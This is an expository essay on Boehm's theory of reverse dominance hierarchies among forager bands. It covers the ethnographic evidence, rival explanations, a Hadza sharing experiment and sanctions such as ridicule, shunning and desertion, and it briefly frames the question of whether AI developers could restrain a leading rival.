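# Reverse dominance hierarchies: how forager bands hold down would-be rulers, and whether peers could do the same to a leading AI developer

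## Mobile foragers, ape hierarchies and the puzzle of equality

A reverse dominance hierarchy is a social arrangement in which the rank and file act together to dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. The American anthropologist Christopher Boehm set out the idea in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993). Fieldworkers on several continents had reported that among hunter-gatherers who move camp often, no one has the right to give other adults orders, and Boehm wanted to explain why. Others have since built on the idea to argue that humans evolved a milder temper than their ancestors had. The idea also bears on the companies and states racing to build artificial intelligence (AI). They have no common ruler either, and it is an open question whether the rest could hold back one that pulled far ahead.

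### The mobile forager band

Foragers live on wild plants, game and fish, with no crops and no domestic animals except dogs. Most live in bands, which Lee and Daly, in *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Hunters and Gatherers*, describe as nomadic groups of fifteen to fifty people related by kinship. But typical bands also include unrelated households, as Boehm notes in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999). Group size also changes with the seasons. The Innu of eastern Canada wintered in groups of ten to thirty and gathered at fishing sites in summer in groups of up to 200 or 300.

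Forager camps move often. The Hadza of Tanzania traditionally moved every two to five weeks, and some Agta in the Philippines every eighteen days. People also move between camps, so each camp's membership keeps changing, and someone who dislikes the company can join another camp. Because they move so much, people own only what they can carry. They store little food, and the whole camp eats a large animal before it rots.

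Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Fiercely Egalitarian*, compared 666 paragraphs of published fieldwork on four African peoples and found camp-wide sharing of big game among the three most mobile of them. Plants and small game mostly stay within the household. Who divides the meat varies. Among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, it may be the person who lent the arrow that made the kill, an unenviable job because people quarrel over the portions. Under what anthropologists call "demand sharing", anyone may ask for part of what another person has, and owners who refuse get a reputation for stinginess. People do dodge these demands, though, and Laws (2022), in *Egalitarianism*, points out that they can hide what they have. She counts this as part of how such societies protect personal freedom.

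Mbuti and San camps make shared decisions, such as those about moving camp, by talking until people agree. The Hadza do this less. The anthropologist James Woodburn wrote that they had no procedure for making joint decisions. That was probably too strong, since one of Thomson's co-authors has watched them deliberate.

Bands have leaders, people whose advice others seek, but no office that carries the right to command. A Ju/'hoan camp has a central figure who inherits the position through the male line but is a chief in name only. The Mbuti of the Congo send a man to deal with neighboring villagers, who tend to take him for a chief. Inside the band he is little more than a messenger, and often plays the clown.

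This equality is mainly political and most consistent among adult men. Parents control their children. Women's say in camp decisions varies widely, and Boehm judged that men usually have more authority, sometimes slightly and sometimes much more. Agta women, who hunt wild pigs with dogs and arrows as men do, have a major say.

### The peoples and the evidence

A handful of peoples supply much of what anthropologists know about how bands deal with domineering members.

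- The Ju/'hoansi, whom older books call the !Kung, live in the Kalahari on both sides of the border between Botswana and Namibia. They belong to the San, a wider set of southern African foraging peoples. The Marshall family worked on the Namibian side from the 1950s. Richard Lee, co-editor of the Cambridge encyclopedia, worked in Botswana in the 1960s and 1970s, as he recalls in *Hunter-Gatherers and Human Evolution*. Women bring in more of the food than men do, according to Lee's *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in an egalitarian society*.
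- The Hadza live around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. Woodburn began his fieldwork there in the late 1950s.
- The Mbuti hunt with nets and bows in the Ituri rainforest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Colin Turnbull lived with them in the 1950s.
- The Utku are a small Inuit group in the Canadian Arctic. Jean Briggs stayed with them from 1963 to 1965 and described their horror of open hostility in *Never in Anger* (1970). For other Inuit groups of the region, much rests on the explorer Knud Rasmussen, who traveled there in the 1920s.
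- The Batek live in the rainforest of peninsular Malaysia, where Kirk and Karen Endicott worked in the 1970s. Batek norms stop any person or group from monopolizing a necessity of life.

All of this evidence comes from ethnography, in which a fieldworker lives with a people for months or years, learns the language, and writes down what they do and what they say about it. The method catches things that no questionnaire would, but it depends on very few observers. Of the 666 paragraphs that Thomson and colleagues analyzed, 363 concern San groups, and the 211 on the Mbuti come from just five documents. Fieldworkers also read one another's work, and they are more likely to record a practice that keeps people equal than to record its absence. Sometimes they misinterpret what they see. In a 1958 report, Marshall credited the Ju/'hoan central figure with a headman's real authority, a mistake that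 later work corrected.

Rare events are even harder to observe, and Knauft (1987), in *Reconsidering Violence in Simple Human Societies*, showed how easily a visitor can miss killings. Lee's survey of the !Kung found 29.3 homicides per 100,000 people a year, almost three times the American rate at the time, yet an earlier book on the same people was titled *The Harmless People*. The two can be reconciled because, at Lee's rate, a band of fifty would see one killing in about 68 years, and a fieldworker who spent two years among 300 people would have roughly a one-in-six chance of being there for one. Turnbull reported no Mbuti violence that he had not witnessed himself, so the lack of killings in his books is weak evidence that there were none. Rasmussen, by contrast, asked about killings and found that in one Central Inuit community of fifteen grown men, nine had killed someone and two more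 had tried.

Accounts of killings therefore come mostly from memory. Lee arrived in the 1960s and had to rely on what people told him to reconstruct deaths from as far back as 1920. Such stories are retold for years before a researcher writes them down, and they come from the survivors, so when a camp killed a man as a bully, his own account is missing.

Colonial contact may also have changed how violent foragers were. By the 1970s a government-appointed headman lived in !Kung territory and probably discouraged violence; elsewhere, conquest may have made it worse. In what anthropologists call the Kalahari debate, Edwin Wilmsen and others went much further, arguing that San sharing and nomadism were a culture of poverty developed at the bottom of a larger economy. Lee and Daly reply that many San groups lived independently as hunters into the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, citing archaeology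 and the Ju/'hoansi's own account of their past. Although Lee is a party to this dispute, the archaeological evidence doesn't depend on him.

The best answer to all these doubts is that the same practices appear among the Hadza, the Mbuti and the San, who probably share no recent ancestry and were studied by different people. Thomson and colleagues concede that they picked these peoples because they are the famous cases, so the match may make the theory look stronger than it is. Even so, far more observations support the absence of commanders and the wide sharing of meat than support any single story about the fate of a bully.

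### Dominance and prestige

Dominance is rank gained by force, threat or intimidation, while prestige is rank that others freely grant for skill, knowledge or generosity. According to Zeng, Cheng and Henrich in *Dominance in Humans*, people fear and avoid dominant individuals but admire prestigious ones and want to be near them, partly to learn from them.

In the mid-1980s, Boehm saw dominance among the chimpanzees of Gombe, in Tanzania. A burly adolescent named Freud was charging about with his hair on end, which is a bid for status among chimpanzees. Goblin, the top-ranking or "alpha" male, caught him, dragged him and kicked him while Freud screamed and cowered. Prestige works differently. A San man who knows game well has prestige if his neighbors give weight to what he suggests about a hunt, though nothing obliges them to follow it. After a long run of success, he may stop hunting for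 a while so that other men can get the attention. A band can have many people with prestige and no one who is dominant.

Adult male chimpanzees form a nearly linear dominance hierarchy, and every adult must greet a higher-ranking male with submissive grunts. High rank brings better access to food and more matings.

Game theory offers a reason such hierarchies are so common among animals that live in groups. Suppose two equally matched animals want a piece of food worth 2, and the loser of a fight suffers harm worth −6. If both fight, each has an even chance of gaining 2 or losing 6, an average of −2. An animal that expects its rival to fight does better by walking away with 0. If both use the same cue to decide who yields, such as size, the result of an earlier fight, or who got there first, one takes the food and neither gets hurt. Neither animal gains by changing its behavior alone, so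 the arrangement lasts. By this reasoning, we should expect hierarchies, so a group without one needs explaining.

An alpha chimpanzee is more of a bully than a ruler. Goblin could take nearly anything he wanted and often broke up fights, but he couldn't tell the others where to forage or make them join a patrol. A silverback gorilla, the mature male who heads a group of females, has more control because he decides where the group travels. Bonobos are milder because coalitions of females offset the males' power. Boehm still placed all three species toward the despotic end of the scale.

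### The U-shaped curve

The apes most closely related to humans are all hierarchical, so their common ancestor with humans probably was too. Chiefdoms with hereditary leaders spread from about 5,000 years ago, and kingdoms and states followed. Mobile foragers are less hierarchical than apes or these later societies. In 1991 Bruce Knauft proposed that hierarchy in the human line had followed a U-shaped curve: high among ape-like ancestors, low through a long age of foraging, and high again some time after farming began.

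The left arm of the U is an inference from living apes. The bottom assumes that ancient foragers lived much as recent mobile ones do, which several scholars dispute. Even if they didn't, the equality of recent bands would still need explaining. It would be odd for chiefs and kings to have arisen in so many places if humans had no inherited leaning toward dominance, but if they do have one, something must keep it in check in a Hadza camp.

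### Automatic leveling

For decades anthropologists tried to explain foragers' equality by the circumstances of foraging life. Morton Fried, whose 1967 work did much to define "egalitarian society", wrote about leveling mechanisms. Boehm later called most of the proposed mechanisms automatic, because they would keep people equal without anyone intending it.

Boehm and colleagues list many proposed explanations for equality among nomadic foragers. Nomads can't pile up goods. Wild food is scattered and unpredictable, so it is hard for one man to control. Nearly everyone of the same sex can do the same work, so nobody depends on a specialist. Camps change their membership too fast for anyone to build a following, which was Turnbull's explanation for the Mbuti. Some explanations applied only to particular societies. In parts of Aboriginal Australia, each man defers to certain men and outranks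 certain others, and because these relationships differ from man to man, no one outranks the whole group.

The !Kung offer some support for this. When some of them settled down, centralized leaders and differences in wealth appeared. But Boehm had a strong counterexample. Many farming peoples live in permanent villages, store food and keep a stable membership, yet they have weak leaders and decide by consensus, so something other than nomadism must keep them equal.

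Chimpanzees are also hard to explain under the theory. They own nothing, store nothing and forage in shifting parties for scattered food, yet they have a dominance hierarchy. A defender of automatic leveling could fairly answer that a male chimpanzee has nowhere to go, since the males of the next community are likely to kill him on sight, whereas a Hadza man can join another camp. The Datoga, cattle herders who share the Hadza's territory, suggest that this is the right distinction. They may move often too, but their groups have a steadier membership, their wealth passes down within families, and first-born sons of household heads inherit leadership. Moving camp therefore does little to weaken a would-be boss unless the people under him can leave and still make a living.

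That preserves part of the theory, but it means leveling is not automatic. People can move to other camps because they keep up ties there through marriage, visits and gifts, and the Ju/'hoansi put steady effort into a gift network called *hxaro*. Meat sharing, which Fried also counted among the leveling mechanisms, continues partly because people shame those who hold back.

Boehm also objected that traveling light evens out possessions but doesn't stop a strong man from bullying a weak one. His other objection was that a leveling mechanism is needed only if someone would otherwise rise above the rest. Fried had denied that humans have any drive to dominate, relying on what was known about apes in 1967, before Jane Goodall and Toshisada Nishida had published their accounts of dominance hierarchies among male chimpanzees. Drawing on these accounts, Boehm concluded that the drive was real and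 that followers were deliberately suppressing it.

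## What a reverse dominance hierarchy is

In Boehm's account, a band without a boss still has a dominance hierarchy, but a reversed one, with the ordinary members on top. He wrote in *Hierarchy in the Forest* that "the weak combine forces to actively dominate the strong". The strong, in his sense, are any people who would dominate the others if allowed to, including leaders the others had chosen.

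Boehm argued in *Interactions of Culture and Natural Selection in the Upper Paleolithic* that people in forager bands are just as inclined to hierarchy as people in chiefdoms or states. A visitor may conclude that they don't want power, because nobody gives orders in a camp where the many have succeeded in holding down would-be rulers.

### Boehm's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. People tend to seek dominance over others.
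2. They dislike submitting even more, so someone who can't be sure of ruling would rather have no ruler at all.
3. In a small community people find that they share this dislike, and it enters their ethos, the values by which they judge one another. A private feeling becomes group policy: no adult may boss the others.
4. When an upstart tries it anyway, the others act as a single coalition and dominate the upstart.

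Suppose ten men of about equal strength live in a band. Each would like to be on top, but has a nine in ten chance of ending up under somebody else, so they are all better off with a rule against bosses. A man much stronger than the rest would have less reason to accept the rule, and he is the one it has to restrain.

The first step is the hardest to test. Boehm's argument fits a camp where nobody tries to dominate as well as one full of failed upstarts, because he can always reply that fear of the others keeps everyone modest. How people behave once that fear is gone is more informative. The !Kung who acquired leaders after settling down fit his view, but settling also changed much else in their lives.

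The second step has parallels in other apes. Chimpanzees, bonobos and gorillas dislike domination and sometimes form small coalitions against it. Captive female gorillas that already had a younger male leader have united to drive away a new silverback. Boehm concluded that the ancestor humans share with these apes could also form coalitions against domination.

Apes lack the third step, which Boehm thought depended on language. Band members spend much of the day in small parties, so a bully can often act where few people see it. His victims have to be able to tell the others, who then have to weigh the story and agree on what he did. Boehm thought people did this through gossip. Once they can agree in this way, their shared dislike turns into "what amounts to social policy", as Boehm wrote in a passage of his 1993 article that P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*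 reprints.

The fourth step requires the group to be nearly unanimous. If a bare majority punishes a man and his friends defend him, the camp splits into factions, and the fight that follows may do more damage than he did. This helps explain why Boehm linked the arrangement to small, independent communities. He suspected that the arrangement also helps keep communities small, because people who won't take orders keep splitting their groups, and the resulting small groups find it easier to unite against a leader. But leaders with so little power are not much good at stopping serious fights.

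Boehm claimed that equality exists because people intend it. Lee had already written in 1979 that !Kung followers hold back any man who starts to rise above them, and James Howe had suggested something similar about the Cuna, a settled people of Panama. In 1982 Woodburn traced the equality of three African forager peoples to their own intentions. Boehm extended the claim to small egalitarian societies in general, whatever they lived on. He speculated that a single successful rebellion might have been enough to start the practice, since neighboring bands would have heard of it and could have copied it.

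### The survey of 48 societies

To support the general claim, Boehm collected reports on 48 small societies, including farming and herding tribes as well as forager bands. He looked at what followers did when a leader overstepped, and found responses ranging from criticism to killing. He searched for ethnographies rich in such detail, and admitted that he had not drawn a sample.

Boehm counted behavior as leveling only if people intended it as leveling. The Gebusi of New Guinea killed people they took for sorcerers, who tended to be people they saw as unusually aggressive. Boehm and colleagues set this case aside, despite its resemblance to leveling, because Knauft, who had studied the Gebusi, didn't believe they were consciously picking out aggressive people.

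A collection made this way is good evidence that deliberate leveling occurs under very different ways of life. But we can't use the 48 to estimate what share of small societies practice it, because Boehm chose reports for their information on leveling. Thomson and colleagues got a different impression when they searched a worldwide ethnography database for material on status and stratification among foragers. They found 1,280 paragraphs on 73 cultures, and the first 400 contained little about equality and a good deal about hierarchy. We can't estimate the share from this search either. They suspected that their search terms had skewed the result, and narrowed their study to Africa.

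### Anarchy, wealth and immediate returns

A band has no government, so it is an anarchy in the plain sense of the word. Many anarchists hope for a society in which nobody coerces anybody, but among Boehm's foragers the group freely coerces individuals and does not let them coerce it.

A society can have a reverse dominance hierarchy without equal wealth. Herders can own herds of very different sizes and still refuse to take orders from the man with the most cattle. *The Evolution of Equality* (McCall and Widerquist 2015) placed egalitarian societies on a scale from weak to strong. Weakly egalitarian societies have no real political hierarchy and only modest differences in rank, wealth and power. Strongly egalitarian societies also have powerful sharing practices. A society anywhere on this scale might hold down its would-be rulers.

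Woodburn's theory is easier to confuse with Boehm's, because Woodburn also insisted that people have to assert equality and don't get it simply by lacking chiefs. Unlike Boehm, he tied equality to a kind of economy. In what he called immediate-return societies, people work for food they will eat soon, choose their company freely, and can all get the materials they need. Nobody depends on any particular person, so nobody can exploit another's dependence. In delayed-return societies, people put labor into projects that yield results later, and they own stored food and valuable equipment for getting more food. Men may also have rights over their female kin, whom they can give in marriage. These arrangements bind people to one another and leave some dependent on others.

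The two men would therefore classify a farming village with full granaries and a weak headman differently. Boehm would call it a reverse dominance hierarchy if the villagers were keeping the headman weak. Woodburn would call it a delayed-return society, with the commitments that make inequality likely. The African comparison gives Woodburn some support. In the three peoples closer to the immediate-return type, individuals formed coalitions, united by shared moral judgments, to suppress hierarchical behavior. The fourth people, closer to the delayed-return type, used fewer means of leveling. A single people of that type is weak evidence, and the types aren't clear-cut, since some foragers with open access to food still control land or decide whom their kin will marry. But the economy seems to affect how much leveling people do, even if no economy makes them do it.

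### Counter-dominance

In 1994 David Erdal and Andrew Whiten proposed counter-dominance, a simpler account than Boehm's. In their account, each person resists domination on their own behalf, and equality results when everyone does so, without any group policy. In a 1996 essay, which the University of Washington's *Health and Income Equity* summarizes, they concluded that foragers typically had no social hierarchy and shared more than kinship or the hope of repayment would explain. Charlton, who wrote about inequality and health, drew on their work to sort human social instincts into "dominant" ones, which promote a hierarchy of power and resources, and "counter-dominant" ones, which promote equal sharing.

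Suppose a man keeps demanding the best cuts of meat. Under counter-dominance, each person he asks refuses him for their own reasons, and he gets nowhere. Under reverse dominance, the camp comes to see him as a bully, and people he has never bothered join in against him. In field reports, the sign of reverse dominance is therefore action by people with no personal grievance.

The reports contain both. According to Woodburn, a Hadza man who felt wronged could kill the offender by stealth, alone and at little risk to himself, which is the most extreme form of counter-dominance. The coalitions that Thomson and colleagues found among the Hadza and their counterparts elsewhere in Africa fit Boehm's account better. The two accounts overlap, because Boehm's second step is more or less counter-dominance, and the dispute is over whether people need the rest of his account. The weaker party needs allies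 only when he can neither leave nor strike back. Boehm, who was hardly neutral, later judged that his hypothesis had won wide acceptance, and listed Erdal and Whiten among those who had resisted it at first.

### Headmen, husbands and good hunters

The Yanomamo live in the forests of Venezuela and Brazil, where they garden as well as hunt. The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described a headman there, Kaobawa, who led mostly by example. If he wanted a job done, he started on it himself and hoped that others would join him. Weak leadership like this is a sign of a reverse dominance hierarchy, in Boehm's sense, only if the headman holds back because he expects the village to turn on him, rather than because he has no way to make people obey or no wish to. An observer who never sees him try to give an order will have trouble telling which reason applies. Chagnon also described headmen whom their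 own people feared, so Yanomamo villagers could not always keep their headmen in check.

The equals in a reverse dominance hierarchy are heads of households, usually men. Boehm described the benefit of a rebellion against an alpha as personal autonomy for all the family heads in the band. A man can order his wife and children around without offending his neighbors as long as he doesn't try to rule their households, so an ordinary dominance hierarchy can exist inside each family while the families together maintain a reversed one.

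A coalition of equals protects only the people it regards as equals, and forager societies differ in whom they include. Some forager parents give children chores but uphold the child's right to refuse, and in some camps women have rituals in which they mock the way men behave. But age and sex can matter even where people share everything they hunt. The blog post *Evading Sharing Rules* quotes an account of one such society, in which the rules for dividing meat favored older people.

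A good hunter's influence comes from prestige. Cheng (2020) proposes that humans evolved to tolerate rank based on prestige and resist rank based on coercion, because followers also gain from a prestigious leader. But this doesn't fully explain why some foragers mock a hunter who isn't modest enough about his kill, and mock the meat as well, even if he has never given an order. Boehm would say they are acting early, before success makes him arrogant and he starts giving orders. A less flattering explanation is that his fame lowers their own standing and they want to bring him down. Either motive would produce the same jokes, so the hunter himself may not know which is behind them.

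### Self-interest and demand sharing

The less flattering reading is close to the one that Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, apply to egalitarian societies in general. They point out that no society is equal in everything, and list seven areas in which supposedly egalitarian peoples are often unequal:

- embodied capital, such as strength and skill
- social capital, such as allies
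- leadership
- gender
- age and knowledge
- material goods and land tenure
- reproduction

Individuals in these societies don't reliably prefer equality either, so Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden define an egalitarian society as one whose circumstances let most individuals secure their own status, autonomy and access to resources.

They credit six processes with keeping such societies relatively equal: demand sharing, pooling risk, leveling status, building a reputation for helpfulness, deciding by consensus, and moving camp. Only leveling status is directly Boehm's subject. The others can work even when there is no upstart to hold down. A hunter may share today as insurance against coming home with nothing tomorrow, and a woman may move to her sister's camp to get away from a bully rather than to restrain him.

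Demand sharing is an example of how equality can come about without anyone aiming at it. Nicholas Blurton Jones proposed that some of it is "tolerated theft". Suppose a hungry hunter has five portions of meat that will soon rot. The first is worth a great deal to him, but the fifth is worth almost nothing. To a neighbor with no food, that fifth portion is worth as much as the first was to the hunter. The neighbor will push harder to get it than the hunter will to keep it, so the hunter lets it go. The same happens with the next neighbor, and the meat spreads through the camp.

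People who live with such demands learn to manage them. *Evading Sharing Rules* retells a story from the anthropologist Fred Myers, who worked among the Pintupi of Australia. A Pintupi man asked Myers for cigarettes, and Myers reacted angrily. The man took no offense and sympathized with Myers for having let people take advantage of him. He showed Myers how to hide a packet in his socks so that he could say he had none, gave him a packet, and mentioned that he had several more buried near his camp. People who want to ask for things also hide their own goods so that they look needy. These habits don't suggest much love of equality, but cigarettes presumably still got shared.

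Much of this is compatible with Boehm's argument. He never claimed that foragers love equality, and he started from people who would dominate if they could. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden mainly disagree with his third step. They can explain a good deal of equality through individuals pursuing their own interests, and need a group policy only where status-leveling requires one. In this respect their account resembles the automatic explanations that Boehm attacked, because people act deliberately but need not intend the equality that results. A weakness of their definition is that scattered families who rarely met and never restrained anyone could count as an egalitarian society, whereas forager bands were puzzling because people lived side by side and still had no boss.

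The article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which publishes responses from other scholars. In one response, *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou accept the article's focus on processes but object that not everyone can use them equally. A woman with small children and few relatives elsewhere may be unable to leave a camp, even if anyone is free to go. In a discussion that aims at consensus, age, sex and recognized expertise affect whose opinion counts. Their response contains no new fieldwork, but its objection applies to Boehm as much as to the article, because someone with few allies will find it hard to form a coalition.

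### The Hadza experiment

Stibbard-Hawkes also worked on an experiment on what individual Hadza prefer when nobody is pressuring them. *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025) describes the design, and *PNAS Nexus* later published the study. The fieldwork took place in 2019 with 117 adults in 11 camps, according to the WSU news release *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*.

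Each participant privately divided tokens, which could later be exchanged for dried banana chips, between themselves and another member of their camp. In one round the participant started with more than the other person, and in another with less. Smith told Spokane Public Radio in *Are people wired to be greedy or generous?* (2026) that earlier games with foragers had usually only let people give. This game also let them take, which is closer to life in a camp where people demand shares.

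When participants started with more, 40.9% gave some away, 30% took more from the other person, and about 29% did neither. When they started with less, 58.8% took from the other person, often more than they needed for an even split, according to Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* (2026). Over both rounds, the most common choice was to take everything. Men and younger people were more likely to share when they had more. People with more exposure to the world outside Hadza country were more willing to accept having less.

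Stibbard-Hawkes told Baylor that the game did produce equality, but only in the round where people started behind. He meant the overall distribution, which can be fairly even when individual choices are not. Suppose two people each start with two chips against another player's eight. The first takes everything and ends with ten, while the second takes nothing and stays at two. Their average is six, close to an even split of five, though neither of them chose an even split.

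The results count heavily against the idea that foragers share because they have a deep private wish for fairness, and they fit Boehm's first two steps rather well. People disliked having less than someone else, and many were happy to have more. When nobody was watching, they held back less than a Hadza camp would normally make them. But banana chips are a small prize, and wanting more food is different from wanting to give orders. Few participants were wholly selfish, and two in five gave something away even though no one could have blamed them for keeping it.

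Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* describes other experiments, in which the Hadza put honey-filled straws into a common pot. How much people contributed depended more on the norms of the camp they were living in at the time than on their personal generosity, and those norms changed as people moved. A shared standard can therefore change what people do, as Boehm's third step requires, although a norm about sharing honey is quite different from a policy against bullies.

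Smith and colleagues leave open two explanations of Hadza sharing. Self-interested people may make one another share by demanding it, or people may share because others enforce a norm of fairness. The first explanation is close to counter-dominance and the second to Boehm's account. The game could not distinguish between them because each participant chose alone.

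## Ridicule, disobedience, shunning and desertion

A sanction is a penalty that people impose on someone for breaking a norm. In Boehm's survey, the sanctions harsher than criticism but milder than killing were ridicule, disobedience, ostracism, desertion, deposing a leader and expulsion. People usually start with mild sanctions, because an upstart who changes his behavior can remain a useful hunter and a good relative. If he ignores these sanctions, they use harsher ones.

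### Insulting the meat

Lee (1969), in *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari*, described how the !Kung ridiculed him over an ox. He was studying how they got their food, so he couldn't share his own. He kept two months' supply of canned goods while his neighbors rarely had enough for a day, and they called him a miser. To thank them with a feast on his last Christmas in the field, he paid £20 for the biggest ox he could find. It weighed about 1,200 pounds, enough by his reckoning to give each of 150 guests at least four pounds of meat.

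For the next ten days, people told him he had bought a bag of bones. Ben!a, a woman of sixty, asked whether he expected them to eat the horns. Tomazo, a fine hunter, said they would eat Christmas with a heavy heart. An old man known for his fierceness warned that so little meat would start a fight. Even a Tswana cattle owner, whom Lee took for an impartial judge, told him the ox was thin to the point of death. Lee searched for another animal, found none, and thought of spending Christmas alone in the bush. On Christmas morning a man named /gaugo cut into the animal's breast and exposed about two inches of fat. He still insisted it was a wreck, and everyone except Lee rolled on the ground laughing. They danced and ate for two days and nights.

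A Tswana man who had grown up among the !Kung told Lee that they always talked this way. A hunter who has killed something big must sit down in silence and, when somebody asks, say that he saw hardly anything. The men who help him fetch the meat complain that he has dragged them out for nothing, and he is supposed to agree. Tomazo explained that a young man who kills a lot of meat starts to think of other people as his servants, and that one day his pride will make him kill somebody. By insulting his meat, Tomazo said, "we cool his heart and make him gentle".

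Lee came to think that the !Kung had good reason to treat him as arrogant. He was the only source of tobacco in a thousand square miles, and he had sometimes cut people off for a few days when they wouldn't cooperate. The joke hurt his feelings, but he still had all the tobacco, which shows that ridicule can embarrass a powerful person without removing the source of his power.

People give up almost nothing by ridiculing someone, and they enjoy it. The !Kung insult every hunter's meat by custom, so nobody has to accuse a particular man of arrogance. Elsewhere, people mock only those who have earned it. The Hadza laughed at a man who tried to get others to work for him, and the Paliyan foragers of India mocked both the men who claimed the gods' backing for their leadership and the gods themselves.

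Ridicule doesn't stop everyone. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner 2005) describes two men who kept acting like big shots after their neighbors mocked them for it. Over the following days the neighbors criticized both men harshly. They refused to share meat with one of them, and he left for a few weeks until tempers cooled. The other was a respected leader and one of the few who owned cattle. He took the criticism in silence, then said that one of his cows was behaving dangerously, slaughtered it and shared the meat widely.

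### Ignoring orders

Inuttiaq headed the Utku family that adopted Jean Briggs, and he also led the band's church services. He was intense in a society that valued mildness. He never lost his temper, and people feared him for it, because they thought such a man could kill if he ever did become angry. According to Boehm's retelling of her book, Inuttiaq began telling the congregation when to stand. At first they obeyed, but more and more of them ignored him, until most people in the iglu stayed seated and he stopped giving the order.

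People could defy him without a confrontation by staying seated, and the more who did so, the safer it was for the next. Boehm assumes that they worried about where his boldness might lead and didn't mind standing up in church itself, but they may simply have found it tiresome. Either way, he frightened people individually but couldn't make thirty of them stand. He kept his position and their respect because he didn't insist.

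Disobedience works well against leaders, who need other people to do things. The Arapaho of North America let one discredited chief keep his title but ignored what he said. Disobedience is less useful against a man who takes what he wants by force, since he isn't asking for anyone's cooperation. It also didn't help Inuttiaq's wife and younger kinsmen, whom he continued to order about.

### Jean Briggs's three months

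People who ostracize someone may stay in the same camp but withdraw their company. The Utku did this to Briggs for three months. In *Emotions Have Many Faces*, Briggs later listed her faults as a daughter. She was sometimes slow to make tea when asked and reluctant to share her supplies, and she snapped at people or sulked. Once, when slush fell from the iglu roof into her typewriter, she threw a knife into a pile of fish, and her visitors left at once.

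About a year into her stay, some American fishermen flew in and borrowed the band's two canoes. They wrecked one and wanted the other, which the Utku needed to reach the food they had stored on an island. Inuttiaq had privately told Briggs to say he didn't want to lend it, and she heatedly told the Americans so. But he had only been voicing a wish. A refusal was rude by Utku standards and might bring reprisals, so he lent them the canoe. The Americans left the next day because new ice was threatening their plane, and the Utku assumed they had gone away angry.

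The whole camp then shunned Briggs, so politely that she didn't realize it. People were friendly when she approached them, but they visited her less often and didn't stay long. She put her unease down to tiredness. She even asked Inuttiaq's father-in-law to take her fishing, which put him in the awkward position of having to refuse. She learned that she was being shunned from letters that two members of the camp had written to the missionaries and given her to keep until the annual plane came. They described her as quick to anger and incapable of learning how to behave.

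A group that shuns someone loses little more than that person's company, but shunning is slow and easy to misread. It also made Briggs's behavior worse. People warmed to her when she stayed calm, then drew back again when loneliness upset her. The Utku spent months punishing her for trying to protect them, and relented after a third party explained what she had been doing. Avoiding her probably made the misunderstanding last longer.

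Boehm treats the shunning of Briggs as leveling, because she had tried to speak for the whole group. He points out that Inuttiaq later told her, unprompted, that he thought she was a leader in her own country. Briggs emphasizes her anger more, since the Utku believed that an angry person might kill. Her explanation also fits their treatment of Niqi, a bad-tempered and ungenerous woman whom they kept at a distance although she had never tried to control anyone. Briggs's ordeal is therefore better evidence of how shunning works than of what the Utku did to upstarts.

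Shunning never changed Niqi, who would help the other women for a while and then go back to her old ways. Inuit used the word *ilira* for a mix of fear, respect and shame, including the fear of being scolded or refused. They told Briggs that nobody could be socialized without it. A bully who lacked *ilira* could presumably tolerate a lot of shunning.

### Moving away

A band can leave an aggressive person behind instead of driving him out. The website Peaceful Societies (2011) reported a conference paper in which Kirk Endicott described this among the Batek. When someone was often aggressive, the rest of the band abandoned him, and even fled from him if they had to. The Batek aired their quarrels loudly in front of the whole camp, and if that didn't settle matters, one of the people involved moved to another group.

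Leaving was easy for the Batek. In the 1970s their camps lasted only a week or two, and they had learned to run from danger in the days of Malay slave raids. But Endicott was summarizing their usual practice, and the one violent incident in the report is a poor example of it. When two men fought over the wife of one of them, nearly everyone ran for higher ground because they feared that an offended deity would flood the camp.

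People can also desert a leader by staying at home. After Mexican soldiers killed Geronimo's family in an attack on an Apache camp, several Apache groups joined forces to take revenge and won a battle under his direction. In *Geronimo: His Own Story*, he recalled that the others were satisfied but he wanted more revenge. It took him several months to persuade two men to join him, and the three set off for Mexico on foot with three days' rations.

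The French anthropologist Clastres (1977) used the story in *Society Against the State* to argue that a war leader in a society without a state can't turn fame into power. The others follow him while they want the same war as he does, and his authority ends with the expedition. According to Clastres, Geronimo spent thirty years trying to lead the Apaches into his private war and never succeeded. Boehm describes Geronimo's followers as deserting him, which seems a little strong for this early episode. The other Apaches didn't go with him, but he still had a place in the tribe, and the three men left their families with it while they were away.

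Fousiwe, a Yanomamo war leader, wanted a war that his people did not, so they let him fight it alone, and he died of many arrow wounds. His wife, Helena Valero, later told the story. Alaykin, a war chief in the Argentine Chaco, told a Spanish officer that if he used orders or force on his comrades, "they would turn their backs on me at once".

Clastres was sure that a chief who tried to use his people for his own ends would always fail. Some Yanomamo villagers feared their own headmen, which suggests that he was too confident. Desertion works best against someone who needs followers, such as a war leader, and less well against a man who can hurt people without help.

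### Deposing and expelling

Some peoples let an unpopular leader stay in the group but took away his position. The Assiniboin of North America could overthrow a chief for being unusually mean. Removing a leader isn't always leveling, though. In Alaska, the crew of a boat that hunted large sea mammals would replace their leader after a season without a kill, which was a judgment on his competence.

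Wiessner followed an attempt to depose a Ju/'hoan village leader in Namibia in the 1990s. The leader had married into the village and risen through his skill at hunting, healing, music and settling quarrels. As he aged he grew selfish, and the landowners and younger villagers spent months building a coalition against him. Much of their criticism was about the tea and sugar he consumed in secret. But each time his reputation was about to reach a new low, he killed a large animal and shared it out, or performed brilliantly for tourists, and won people back. He died before they could remove him. During the dispute, people had shared less and some had talked of splitting the camp.

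Another coalition had more success against a family with less to offer. The wife drank and had affairs, and the children ran wild. The villagers agreed to stop sharing with them and asked Wiessner not to give them anything either. The family left for the town of Tsumkwe. When the wife died a few years later, the village welcomed her husband and children back. Most of the villagers lost little by the expulsion, but it was hard on the husband's close relatives.

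Nobody in that family had tried to rule anyone. People can use the same sanctions against a neighbor they dislike as against a bully, and may do so more easily, because an unpopular neighbor has fewer ways to win them back.

### What Wiessner counted

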